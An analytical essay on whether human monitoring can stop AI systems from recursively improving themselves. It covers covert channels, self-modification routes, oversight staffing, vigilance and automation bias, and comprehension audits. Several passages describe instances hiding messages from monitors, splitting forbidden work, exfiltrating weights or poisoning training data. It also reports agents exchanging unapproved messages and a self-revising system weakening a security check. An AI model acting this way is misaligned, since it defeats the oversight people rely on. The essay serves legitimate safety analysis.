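# Can human monitoring stop AI systems from improving themselves? Covert channels and the limits of oversight

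## What does the claim say?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement makes the next one easier. If the process ran outside human control, people could lose their say over what kind of AI comes next. An obvious safeguard is to watch AI systems and stop any that start to change themselves. According to the monitoring argument, this safeguard must fail because people would have to watch every running copy of every capable system all the time, and the copies could exchange messages that no watcher sees.

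For decades, it was mostly futurists who discussed recursive self-improvement (RSI). AI companies are now starting to pursue it, and some of the people involved are alarmed, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reports in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). In a small test, Conitzer acted as an ordinary user and asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch, which it did after a single prompt. When asked to improve the model, the system tried a range of changes, apparently with some success. The model was far weaker than the system that trained it, as expected given how little computing power an ordinary user gets.

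### Instances, weights and successors

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 copies of one AI model on research tasks. The core of the model is a very large file of numbers, its *weights*. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model behaves. All 1,000 copies use the same weights, but each running copy is a separate *instance* with its own task and context, meaning the text it has read and written so far. One instance may be cleaning data while another looks for a bug. The *scaffold* is the ordinary software around the model: the prompts, tools, memory files and the code that runs it all. If the laboratory has some instances work on designing or training next year's model, that model is a *successor*.

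*Self-modification* is any lasting change that an AI system makes to its own weights, scaffold or memory. If an instance finds a useful trick during a task and then ends, the trick disappears with its context and the system is unchanged. If the instance writes the trick into a memory file that the other 999 instances read, it has modified the system, even though the weights are the same. Building a successor is a separate case because it can leave the present model unchanged, so monitoring the old weights would not detect it.

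The "self" in self-improvement is therefore ambiguous. *How evolutionary lineages of LLMs can plan their own future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two possible selves for a chatbot, the running assistant (an instance) and the whole line of assistants that one company develops. An instance that helps to train a successor improves the line but not itself. Below, an AI's "self" means an instance unless otherwise specified, but RSI covers improvement of either the instance or the line.

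The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

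The inference to "better machines" is short and hard to fault. An explosion also requires the gains from later rounds of improvement to be large enough. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some scale of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never passes 20 points, however many rounds there are. If each round instead adds more than the one before, the total has no ceiling. Only the second case fits the definition of RSI used here, and Good's definition of the machine does not determine which case applies in reality.

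Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, though Bostrom (2014) keeps it in *Superintelligence*. Good hoped the machine would advise people on how to control it, and monitoring is the plan for people who would rather not depend on its advice.

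### The five steps

Set out in order, the monitoring argument runs as follows.

1. Any instance could take part in self-improvement, so people must watch every instance.
2. The watch must be continuous, and the watchers must understand what they see.
3. Instances can communicate in ways that the watchers do not see.
4. That hidden communication is enough to carry self-improvement forward.
5. If monitoring cannot block self-improvement, nothing else can.

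In the laboratory example, if the staff watch only 990 of the 1,000 instances, the other ten are free to work on a better training method. If the staff watch all 1,000 but only during office hours, the work can go on at night. If they watch at all hours but cannot follow the mathematics on the screen, their watching does not help. Even if they watch every instance at all hours and understand everything in plain view, the instances still have to share files to do the research, and a file that looks like ordinary work might also carry a message. Computer-security researchers call this a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody meant it for communication. Ten instances might use such a channel to split up a forbidden project so that each did a piece that looked harmless.

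Steps 3 and 4 are easy to confuse, but the argument depends on keeping them separate, because a hidden channel might exist and still be too narrow to matter. Sending a signal that means "now" takes a tiny fraction of the capacity needed to send a full set of weights. At this point, it is an open question which of the two self-improvement would require.

The argument also has two possible conclusions. Steps 1 to 4, if they hold, establish that *monitoring* cannot block RSI. Step 5 is needed for the much broader conclusion that *nothing* can. Someone might accept the narrower conclusion and look for another way to block RSI.

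### Who holds which step

No single published text seems to state all five steps. The closest is *On monitorability of AI* by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2024), which gives a long list of reasons why monitoring advanced AI must fail. He writes that there could be trillions of agents, too many to monitor individually, that people react far more slowly than computers, and that hostile systems could use encryption and data hiding to evade detection. Together, these reasons cover most of steps 1 to 3.

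Yampolskiy's thesis, however, is about prediction. The paper defines "monitorability" as the ability to predict a system's advanced capabilities before they appear. The formal definition sets a very demanding standard: a function that takes any possible input and returns the combinations of advanced capabilities that the system might then show. A guard who sees an instance overwrite a file it should not touch can stop it by cutting the power, without having predicted anything. So Yampolskiy could be right about prediction even if the monitoring argument is wrong about blocking. Yampolskiy doesn't hold step 5 either, since the paper lists partial remedies, such as keeping full logs of a system's history and having AI systems check one another.

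Step 1 draws on a standard assumption about motive, which the law professor Peter Salib disputes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). According to Salib, most forecasts of AI risk assume that a system able to improve itself would do so as far as it could, since more ability helps with almost any goal, and that people might not notice until too late. Salib thinks most such systems would have good reason to hold back, because a more capable successor might not share their goals. Strictly, step 1 requires only that systems could improve themselves, not that they would. But if Salib is right, far fewer instances would use the opportunity step 1 describes.

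Many others share the view in step 2. *Regulating AI Agents (2026)* describes effective human oversight as difficult in practice when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and more so when agents and their subagents interact. Conitzer focuses on human understanding, using the case of an AI system that does all the work of building its successor while people only approve each stage. Conitzer compares these people with a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman system that recommends a stronger one.

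None of the works that support the other steps argues for step 4, that hidden messages would be enough for self-improvement. Yampolskiy's remarks on data hiding concern evading a monitor, which is different from running a research programme undetected.

The closest match for step 5 is weak. *An analysis of systemic risk and architectural requirements*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a table of four defences (formal proofs, isolation, monitoring and training) and how each fails once a system can modify itself, with about a line of argument for each. The entry on isolation relies on a prediction that economic or operational pressure will lead people to connect the system to the outside world. It doesn't address what isolation could achieve if people kept it in place.

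Others plainly reject step 5. The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book urging a halt to the development of superintelligence. Its page *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* concludes that states could find and monitor all the relevant facilities, because progress now takes enormous amounts of computing and electrical power. This proposal still relies on monitoring, but of buildings, which are far fewer than AI instances. If it works, it undercuts step 1 as well.

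### Three meanings of "infeasible"

People who call monitoring infeasible may mean that it is too costly, unreliable, or impossible in principle. These claims rest on different evidence and have different implications.

The most familiar complaint about human monitoring is its cost. Companies deploy AI agents so that people don't have to supervise them, and *Regulating AI Agents* warns that the expense of oversight can undermine that core selling point even where oversight works. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)*, a paper on AI and national security, treats thorough human review as a final backstop but acknowledges that it limits machines to human speed. Still, the laboratory could pay for monitoring, run ten instances where it now runs 1,000, or be required by law to monitor. The cost of monitoring therefore supports a prediction that people will not do it properly, but does not prove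 that they cannot.

Unreliability is a more serious problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability (2025)*, a position paper on reading the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer, acknowledges that every method of oversight misses some misbehaviour. It recommends several layers of monitoring whose failures are, hopefully, uncorrelated. Suppose a monitor catches 99 of every 100 forbidden changes, and attempts are independent. Over 100 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Adding an equally good monitor whose mistakes are unrelated reduces that chance to about 1 per cent, but a second monitor that misses exactly what the first one misses adds nothing. Hidden communication is worrying because it might get past every layer for the same reason.

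Claims of impossibility in principle come from mathematics. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can determine, from a system's certified safety today, whether a safety property will survive the system's next self-modification. The proof relies on Rice's theorem (1953), by which no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

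Gumbau Mezquita states explicitly that the theorem covers what programs do, not plain facts about how they are written, such as their length. Whether the weights file has changed since yesterday is also a plain fact, and a computer can check it by comparing the two versions. The result therefore applies to a monitor that must allow safe changes and block unsafe ones, but not to a monitor that blocks all changes. A laboratory that blocked all changes would also have to give up their benefits.

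Monitoring may be worth having even if complete control is provably impossible. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Sawsan Haider argues that nobody can have complete control of a self-improving superintelligence. By complete control, Haider means predicting all its actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider still recommends imperfect safeguards with a small error rate, because they offer significant protection. The monitoring argument therefore holds only if monitoring is so unreliable, rather than merely imperfect, that self-improvement would get through anyway.

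### Blocking and noticing in time

A monitor can also be useful without blocking anything. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, another LessWrong post, recommends that companies, at a minimum, log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs afterwards and follow up anything that looks wrong. This can't stop a change as it happens, but it may still be enough if people can undo the change.

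Let *d* be the time it takes to detect a change, *r* the time to respond, and *u* the time until nobody can reverse it. Detection is enough when *d* + *r* is less than *u*. If an instance plants an instruction in the shared memory file on Monday night, and an engineer finds it on Tuesday and restores Sunday's copy, the laboratory loses a day's work. But if the instance has sent the weights to a computer elsewhere, the engineer can't reverse that on Tuesday. Some routes to improvement are slower and easier to spot than others. Salib observes that a system trying to improve its own hardware might have to build a semiconductor factory, which would give people a better chance of noticing.

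We can only guess how long *u* would be in a real case of RSI. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* says that human decision-makers need days or weeks to understand a threat and coordinate a response, while a superintelligent system could act worldwide in hours. But the estimate of hours applies to a system that has finished improving. The same passage says the improvement would take weeks, so a response within days could still arrive in time if someone noticed near the start. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly cautions that a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare.

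A block also does not have to last forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, accepts that people probably cannot stop AI research completely, and asks how much time they can gain and what they could do with it. Monitoring that worked for twenty years and then failed would technically support the monitoring argument, but it might still have been well worth doing.

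Each step can be tested separately. Every instance needs a watcher (step 1) only if stopping self-improvement requires watching the instances themselves, rather than the weights, scaffolds and training runs they would have to change. Whether anyone can watch continuously and understand what they see (step 2) depends on the limits of human attention and on whether AI systems can do the watching instead. The claim about unseen messages (step 3) depends on whether anyone can detect covert channels or rule them out. Whether such messages suffice (step 4) depends on how much a covert channel can carry compared with what self-improvement would have to send, and on whether AI systems would try to get around a block at all. The claim that nothing else would work (step 5) is false if any other block succeeds, whether that is a proof that a change is safe before anyone makes it, control of the few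 chokepoints that self-improvement must pass through, or a ban that states can verify.

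## What would have to be watched to stop an AI from improving itself?

Step 1 of the monitoring argument is that people must watch every instance because any instance could take part in self-improvement. That reason isn't enough on its own. Any customer could rob a bank, but the bank guards its vault rather than following every customer around town. Whether an AI laboratory can similarly guard certain places instead of watching every instance depends on what has to change for a system to become more capable, and on how many places that change can happen in.

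### The routes

Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, gave an early list of the levels at which an AI could improve itself. The four main ones are hardware, learning, code and the goal system. Turchin adds the acquisition of outside resources, changes in the number of AIs, and organisations in which people and AI make improvements together. Counting sublevels, there are about 30. Turchin expects diminishing returns at each level but thinks that gains at different levels could multiply. If 30 separate changes each made a system 10 per cent better, together they would make it about 17 times better (1.1³⁰). This assumes that the gains are independent, which they often aren't, because faster code is little use to a system that is waiting for data. Even so, monitoring a single level might not be enough.

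Turchin had in mind a system that rewrites itself, and lists a model of itself and access to its own source code among the necessary conditions. Current systems don't fit this description well. The scaffold is ordinary source code, but most of a model's ability is in its weights, which change through training, and nobody knows how to improve a model by editing them line by line. There is also no separate goal system to rewrite, because whatever goals a model has come from its training and its prompt. And an instance can help train a successor without having a model of itself, as long as it is good at machine learning.

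With those corrections, the main routes are as follows.

| Route | What changes | Who or what must act | Computing | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | A file that later runs read | One instance | Almost none | An edited file |
| Better scaffold | Prompts, tools and surrounding code | An instance that can edit the code | Little, mostly for tests | Code changes, test runs |
| Helper agents | The number of instances on a task | An instance that can start others | Rises with each helper | Usage logs, bills |
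| Better training data | What the next training run reads | An instance that writes or filters data | Small to moderate | New data files, new filters |
| Fine-tuning | Existing weights | Anyone with the weights and some chips | Hours on a few chips, or far more | A training job, a new weights file |
| New weights for a successor | The whole model | Staff, many instances and a large cluster | Thousands of chips for weeks | Cluster records, power use |
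| Faster hardware | The chips | Designers and factories | Large, plus months or years of building | Orders, shipments, construction |

Training a new model, fine-tuning an existing one and writing a note to a memory file take very different amounts of computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and running a finished model takes about two. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training the model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about two and a half weeks on 10,000 chips. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, takes about five hours on eight chips for 100 million tokens. Writing a 500-token note to a memory file takes less than a second of one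 chip's arithmetic. Someone monitoring only for heavy computing would detect the training of a successor, might miss the fine-tuning and could not detect the note.

Small edits can have large effects, though. A change to the filter that selects training text may be only a few lines of code. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used a model to do this filtering. A small model trained on the filtered text scored 64 per cent on a standard knowledge test, with 40 per cent less computing than the previous best method.

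Better software can also substitute for some new hardware. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI. Its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for its May 2025 model and about 52 times for its April 2026 model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. The company warns that the result depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so real training runs will not speed up by as much. Any speed-up would still come from the same chips, so monitoring chip factories would not detect it.

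Changes to a scaffold can also outlast the version that made them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which tainted test tasks led a self-revising system to add an instruction that weakened a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on unrelated tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. Comparing the weights would not have revealed the fault, because it was in the system's written instructions.

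Even when a change is easy to make, finding out whether it helped usually takes a lot of testing. Turchin calls testing the most time-consuming part of self-improvement. In his example, confirming that a chess program is 1 per cent better than its predecessor takes more than 10,000 games, with a score of perhaps 5,050 to 4,950. Even that score is weak evidence, because luck alone would give the new version a lead that large about one time in six if draws are ignored. Reasonable confidence would take about 40,000 games. An instance that wanted to improve its own scaffold in secret would have to run many tests or guess. But a laboratory runs tests all day, so one more batch would not stand out to monitors.

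### Improvement without a self-rewriting agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that recursive improvement doesn't need an agent that modifies itself. AI research and development consists of tasks that AI can automate, such as proposing designs, writing code, running experiments and comparing results. Automating them produces better AI, which can then be used for the next round of the same tasks. The technology as a whole improves recursively, although each tool works on something other than itself. Drexler expects strongly self-modifying agents to lose their usefulness as they become easier to build, because by then the world will probably have very capable AI without them.

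If Drexler is right, a search for a misbehaving instance may find none. In the laboratory with 1,000 instances, one cleans data, another fixes a bug and a third compares test results. Each does what the staff asked, and together their work makes the next model better. However, people can inspect the stages, records and handovers of a research process, which a single mind rewriting itself might not have. Drexler also argues that guiding and monitoring research, unlike taking part in it, can happen outside the central research loop without slowing it down.

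That is a way to supervise improvement, but stopping it would take more. The argument suggests that developers don't need self-rewriting agents, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents they do use will stick to their tasks. An agent might still misuse the process from within, for example by slipping something into the successor's training data.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's figures from 2026 fit Drexler's picture fairly well. As of May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines of code, regardless of who had the idea for them. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median guess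 was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic tried to measure research as well as code in a later publication, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By August 2026, Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude ran none of the measured areas entirely on its own.

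Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, sorted them into categories and had Claude rate how far AI had automated each one. I would not rely too heavily on the rise from 1 to 26 per cent.

A task counts only once the AI leads it rather than collaborates on it, so a steady rise in ability could make many tasks count within a few months. Claude was also grading work by Claude, so the grader might have the same blind spots as the model it graded.

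An experiment described in Anthropic's essay gives some idea of what people still contribute. Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

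Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. Its April 2026 model beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did so only about 20 per cent of the time.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, measures human involvement instead. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) stated that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. This is compatible with Anthropic's 80 per cent, because a change that an engineer describes and an AI writes counts towards both figures.

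Google also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Progress may have sped up in the weeks between the two statements, but the difference also depends partly on what the term means. In that article, it covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

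The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its estimate is only 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

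METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Why the figures do not show a closed loop

People use "closed loop" in two senses, one of which is autonomy. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system proposing, implementing, evaluating and integrating changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. By that standard the loop is not yet closed, since METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Pu and colleagues, by contrast, allow for human approval within RSI, so anyone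 drafting a law would have to choose between the two definitions.

The share of work that humans still do limits how much AI can speed up the whole. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster. The overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI does 60 per cent of the work eight times faster, the laboratory as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 2.1. Even if that 60 per cent took no time at all, the factor could not exceed 2.5, and a limit of this kind remains until AI does all the work (*p* = 1). Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

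The second thing is compounding, which the definition of RSI used here requires. A laboratory could compound its gains with people still involved, so the 88 per cent figure doesn't rule out compounding. A faster pace doesn't establish it. If AI tools double a laboratory's speed once and the speed then stays constant, the laboratory makes eight years of progress in four without any feedback. With compounding, the speed would keep rising. METR's main estimate can't distinguish the two cases because it compares one period with an earlier one.

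*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a way to test whether an AI's improvement procedure has itself improved. Researchers give an earlier and a later version of the procedure the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the successors they produce. To show compounding, they would have to repeat this over several generations and find the later version's advantage growing. The paper examines 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 had compared earlier and later procedures using the same starting point and budget.

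The evidence for a compounding loop is thin, but partly because few people have run the right test. METR's interviewees described "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon contribute to training autonomously. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Instance, model, project or laboratory

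A lasting change has to be stored somewhere. The example laboratory has 1,000 instances but might have only one weights file, one training cluster, one code repository and one shared memory file. If every improvement had to go through one of those four places, step 1 would be false, and people could guard the four places and let the instances work.

Changes to a model's weights can be detected by comparing the file with yesterday's version, however many instances are running. This check would miss a successor trained as a separate model, but someone has to allocate a large computing cluster to train one. That safeguard weakens if AI does the allocating. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models.

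Ginns and colleagues propose organising monitoring around the research project. The AI can act only through a single gateway, ordinary software that records every action and can stop any of them. Before a project starts, people sort the expected actions by risk. Routine work runs at full speed, but every successor model, and any change to the next model's training process or to the tests that will judge it, needs a written case and human approval. People therefore review the steps that self-improvement would require, although the design still needs AI monitors to check each action. They tried the design on five hypothetical incidents, and it stopped three before they took effect.

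Watching the whole laboratory takes even less effort. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, could tell that progress had sped up, but could not have stopped an AI instance from editing a memory file. Even the overall picture depends on access and judgement. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between safety and capabilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

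Step 1 still holds to some extent for the routes that need few resources. The code repository receives many legitimate changes, most of them written by AI, and a guard has to judge each change because blocking them all would stop the laboratory's work. Memory is harder to confine, since an instance can leave a useful note in a bug report, a code comment or any other text that a later instance will read. If a copy of the weights leaves the building, the laboratory's guards can't see what happens to it.

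No one knows whether notes and scaffolds could sustain recursive self-improvement while the weights stay fixed. If they can't, people could block it by guarding training alone. Otherwise, someone or something also has to examine what the individual instances write.

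## Could people watch every AI instance?

The simplest way to examine what instances write is to have people read it. According to step 2 of the monitoring argument, they must watch continuously and understand what they see. Reading, noticing and understanding are separate tasks, and people fail at them for different reasons.

### How many readers would it take?

Suppose an AI instance writes 50 tokens a second without pause. At about three-quarters of a word per token, a common approximation for English, that is 2,250 words a minute. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. Keeping up with one instance therefore takes nine or ten people, each reading a different part of the text. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a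 week, so round-the-clock cover takes 4.2 employees for each reader, or about 40 staff for one instance.

Watching 1,200 instances, about as many as the OpenAI agents that METR found exchanging unapproved messages in July 2026, would take nearly 48,000 readers. At an assumed $100,000 each per year, they would cost about $4.8 billion a year, which a very rich company could pay. A million instances would take about 40 million readers, more than any company could hire.

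The example assumes that instances never pause, readers take no breaks and the text is as easy to read as ordinary prose. The number of staff needed is 4.2 times the number of instances, times the words each writes per minute, times the share of those words that people read, divided by reading speed in words per minute. Changing one assumption can greatly change the total.

| Version of the example | Staff for 1,200 instances | What people don't see |
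|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 47,600 | Nothing |
| The text is code and mathematics, which people read at a quarter of the speed | 190,600 | Nothing |
| Instances write 10 per cent of the time and otherwise wait for tests and tools | 4,800 | Nothing |
| People read a random 5 per cent | 2,400 | The other 95 per cent |
| People read summaries one-fiftieth as long | 950 | Whatever the summaries omit |
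| People read such summaries, and instances write 10 per cent of the time | 95 | Whatever the summaries omit |

Reading the logs the next morning would not reduce these totals, because there would be just as many words to read, and people would learn of a change only after it had happened.

Reading a random sample of AI output is more likely to catch a long project than a single act. A 5 per cent sample has a 5 per cent chance of including a forbidden note that appears in only one passage. If a forbidden project leaves 20 separate traces, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Self-improvement usually needs a lot of testing, so it may well leave many traces, but a reader still has to recognise one.

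Summaries save the most labour, but people would have to read everything to write them. If an AI system writes them instead, the safeguard depends on that system, and people are no longer watching the instances directly.

### Would the readers notice?

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more of the blips on their screens the longer a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter, reviews his experiments and the research that followed.

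Mackworth's "clock test" imitated the radar display. Observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to report an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. Later studies found the same pattern in many other tasks. The decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

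Observers also do worse when signals are rare and when harmless events go by quickly, and both are likely in a log of AI work. The evidence on watching several sources at once is mixed. In a 1963 experiment with three displays, accuracy began to fall from the first signal. Other experiments with 6 to 36 sources found little or no decline over several hours, but the observers missed signals throughout.

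*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports Mackworth's finding that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. A laboratory could therefore have its readers alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, but it would then need about 95,000 staff instead of 48,000.

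Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Observers might become worse at telling signals from harmless events, which is a loss of *sensitivity*. Or they might see as well as before but want more evidence before they report anything, which is a stricter *criterion*. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. Over time, both correct reports and false alarms tended to fall while sensitivity stayed the same, so they had apparently become more reluctant to report. Other experiments found a loss of sensitivity.

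Recent evidence suggests that people miss more signals over a long watch mainly because they become more cautious about reporting and their attention lapses. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), one study found both of these causes along with a loss of sensitivity, but later studies using the same method confirmed only the first two. If that is right, a laboratory could reward staff for reporting doubtful cases, though this would also produce more false alarms. It could also plant known test cases in the logs, since people who train with frequent signals detect more of them even after signals become rare.

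I doubt that the numbers from these experiments apply to reading logs. The clock test was harder in one way, because the pointer's double step was over in an instant, whereas a reader can go back to a log. But Mackworth's observers knew exactly what a signal looked like, and a person reading an AI's research notes may not.

### Deferring to the machine

A reader who notices something odd may still let it pass because the AI is usually right. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly *automation bias*. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe an extreme case in which a person's job is to approve a decision that a computer has already made. They write that such a person adds only a "veneer of human oversight" to an automatic process, even with instructions on when to intervene.

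Lisanne Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a related problem. Automating a task can make it harder to supervise, because the people left in charge get less practice at it. They then lack the skill to step in when the machine fails, even though they are kept there mainly to do that.

There is now some experimental evidence of this with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Developers who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they didn't save a significant amount of time. Because they were learning something new, the results may not apply to experts checking familiar work. But AI research constantly produces unfamiliar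 code, and experts report losing touch with it. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

They also measured human review in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes.

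Fewer comments per line could mean that the code got better, or that reviewers did as much reviewing as before while the amount of code grew. If reviewers write the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, comments per line fall to about 35 per cent of their earlier level, which is close to what happened with the AI-assisted changes.

Deference can be reduced, however. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A laboratory can make its staff accountable in this way, and comprehension audits are one proposed method.

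### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit*, in which independent experts pick a piece of finished research and test whether the people responsible for it understand it. Most AI audits examine a model or its code instead. The research might be a new dataset, a completed experiment or a change to how the laboratory trains its models. It counts as one contribution even if hundreds of agents worked on it, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it.

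The auditors first study the code, experiments and decision records. They then call the team to a meeting of about 90 minutes, with too little notice to cram. As in a thesis defence, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. For each important question, at least one team member must give an adequate answer. Nobody has to explain the model's behaviour beyond what the field understands.

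A team that fails must pause any release that depends on the work until it fixes the problem. If it keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. This would give a laboratory a reason to slow its agents to a pace its staff can follow.

The number of audits needed depends on what share of contributions would fail. If that share is *f*, then *n* random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When a quarter would fail, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding one. When a tenth would fail, 22 audits give a 90 per cent chance. Bodkin and colleagues suggest 22 audits for a first trial at one laboratory, with two auditors working full-time for about three months. They estimate that the trial would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding training and arranging access.

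That is tiny compared with 48,000 readers, but the audits could reveal that a laboratory had generally stopped understanding its own research. They would be a poor way to find a single bad change, since 22 random audits among 1,000 contributions have only a 2.2 per cent chance of including it. Auditing suspicious contributions instead would improve the odds, but only if the bad change looked suspicious.

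A team could also pass the audit while missing a harmful change. If an instance had slipped something into the training data, the researchers might still explain the dataset's purpose, filters and test results well without knowing about the addition. No laboratory has tried the scheme yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if a first trial found no gaps in understanding, this could mean either that the staff were well informed or that the audit didn't work.

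Still, audits count against the more demanding reading of step 2. Nobody has to understand every line as an instance writes it, as long as someone understands the change before the laboratory relies on it.

### Control and oversight

Whether a later check is enough depends on its purpose. Manheim and Homewood distinguish *control* from *oversight*. Control is the technical and operational measures taken before or during an action to prevent a failure. Oversight is either review after the action or governance work such as setting policy. In the example laboratory, a lock that stops instances from writing to the weights file is control, while an engineer's reading of Monday's log on Tuesday is oversight.

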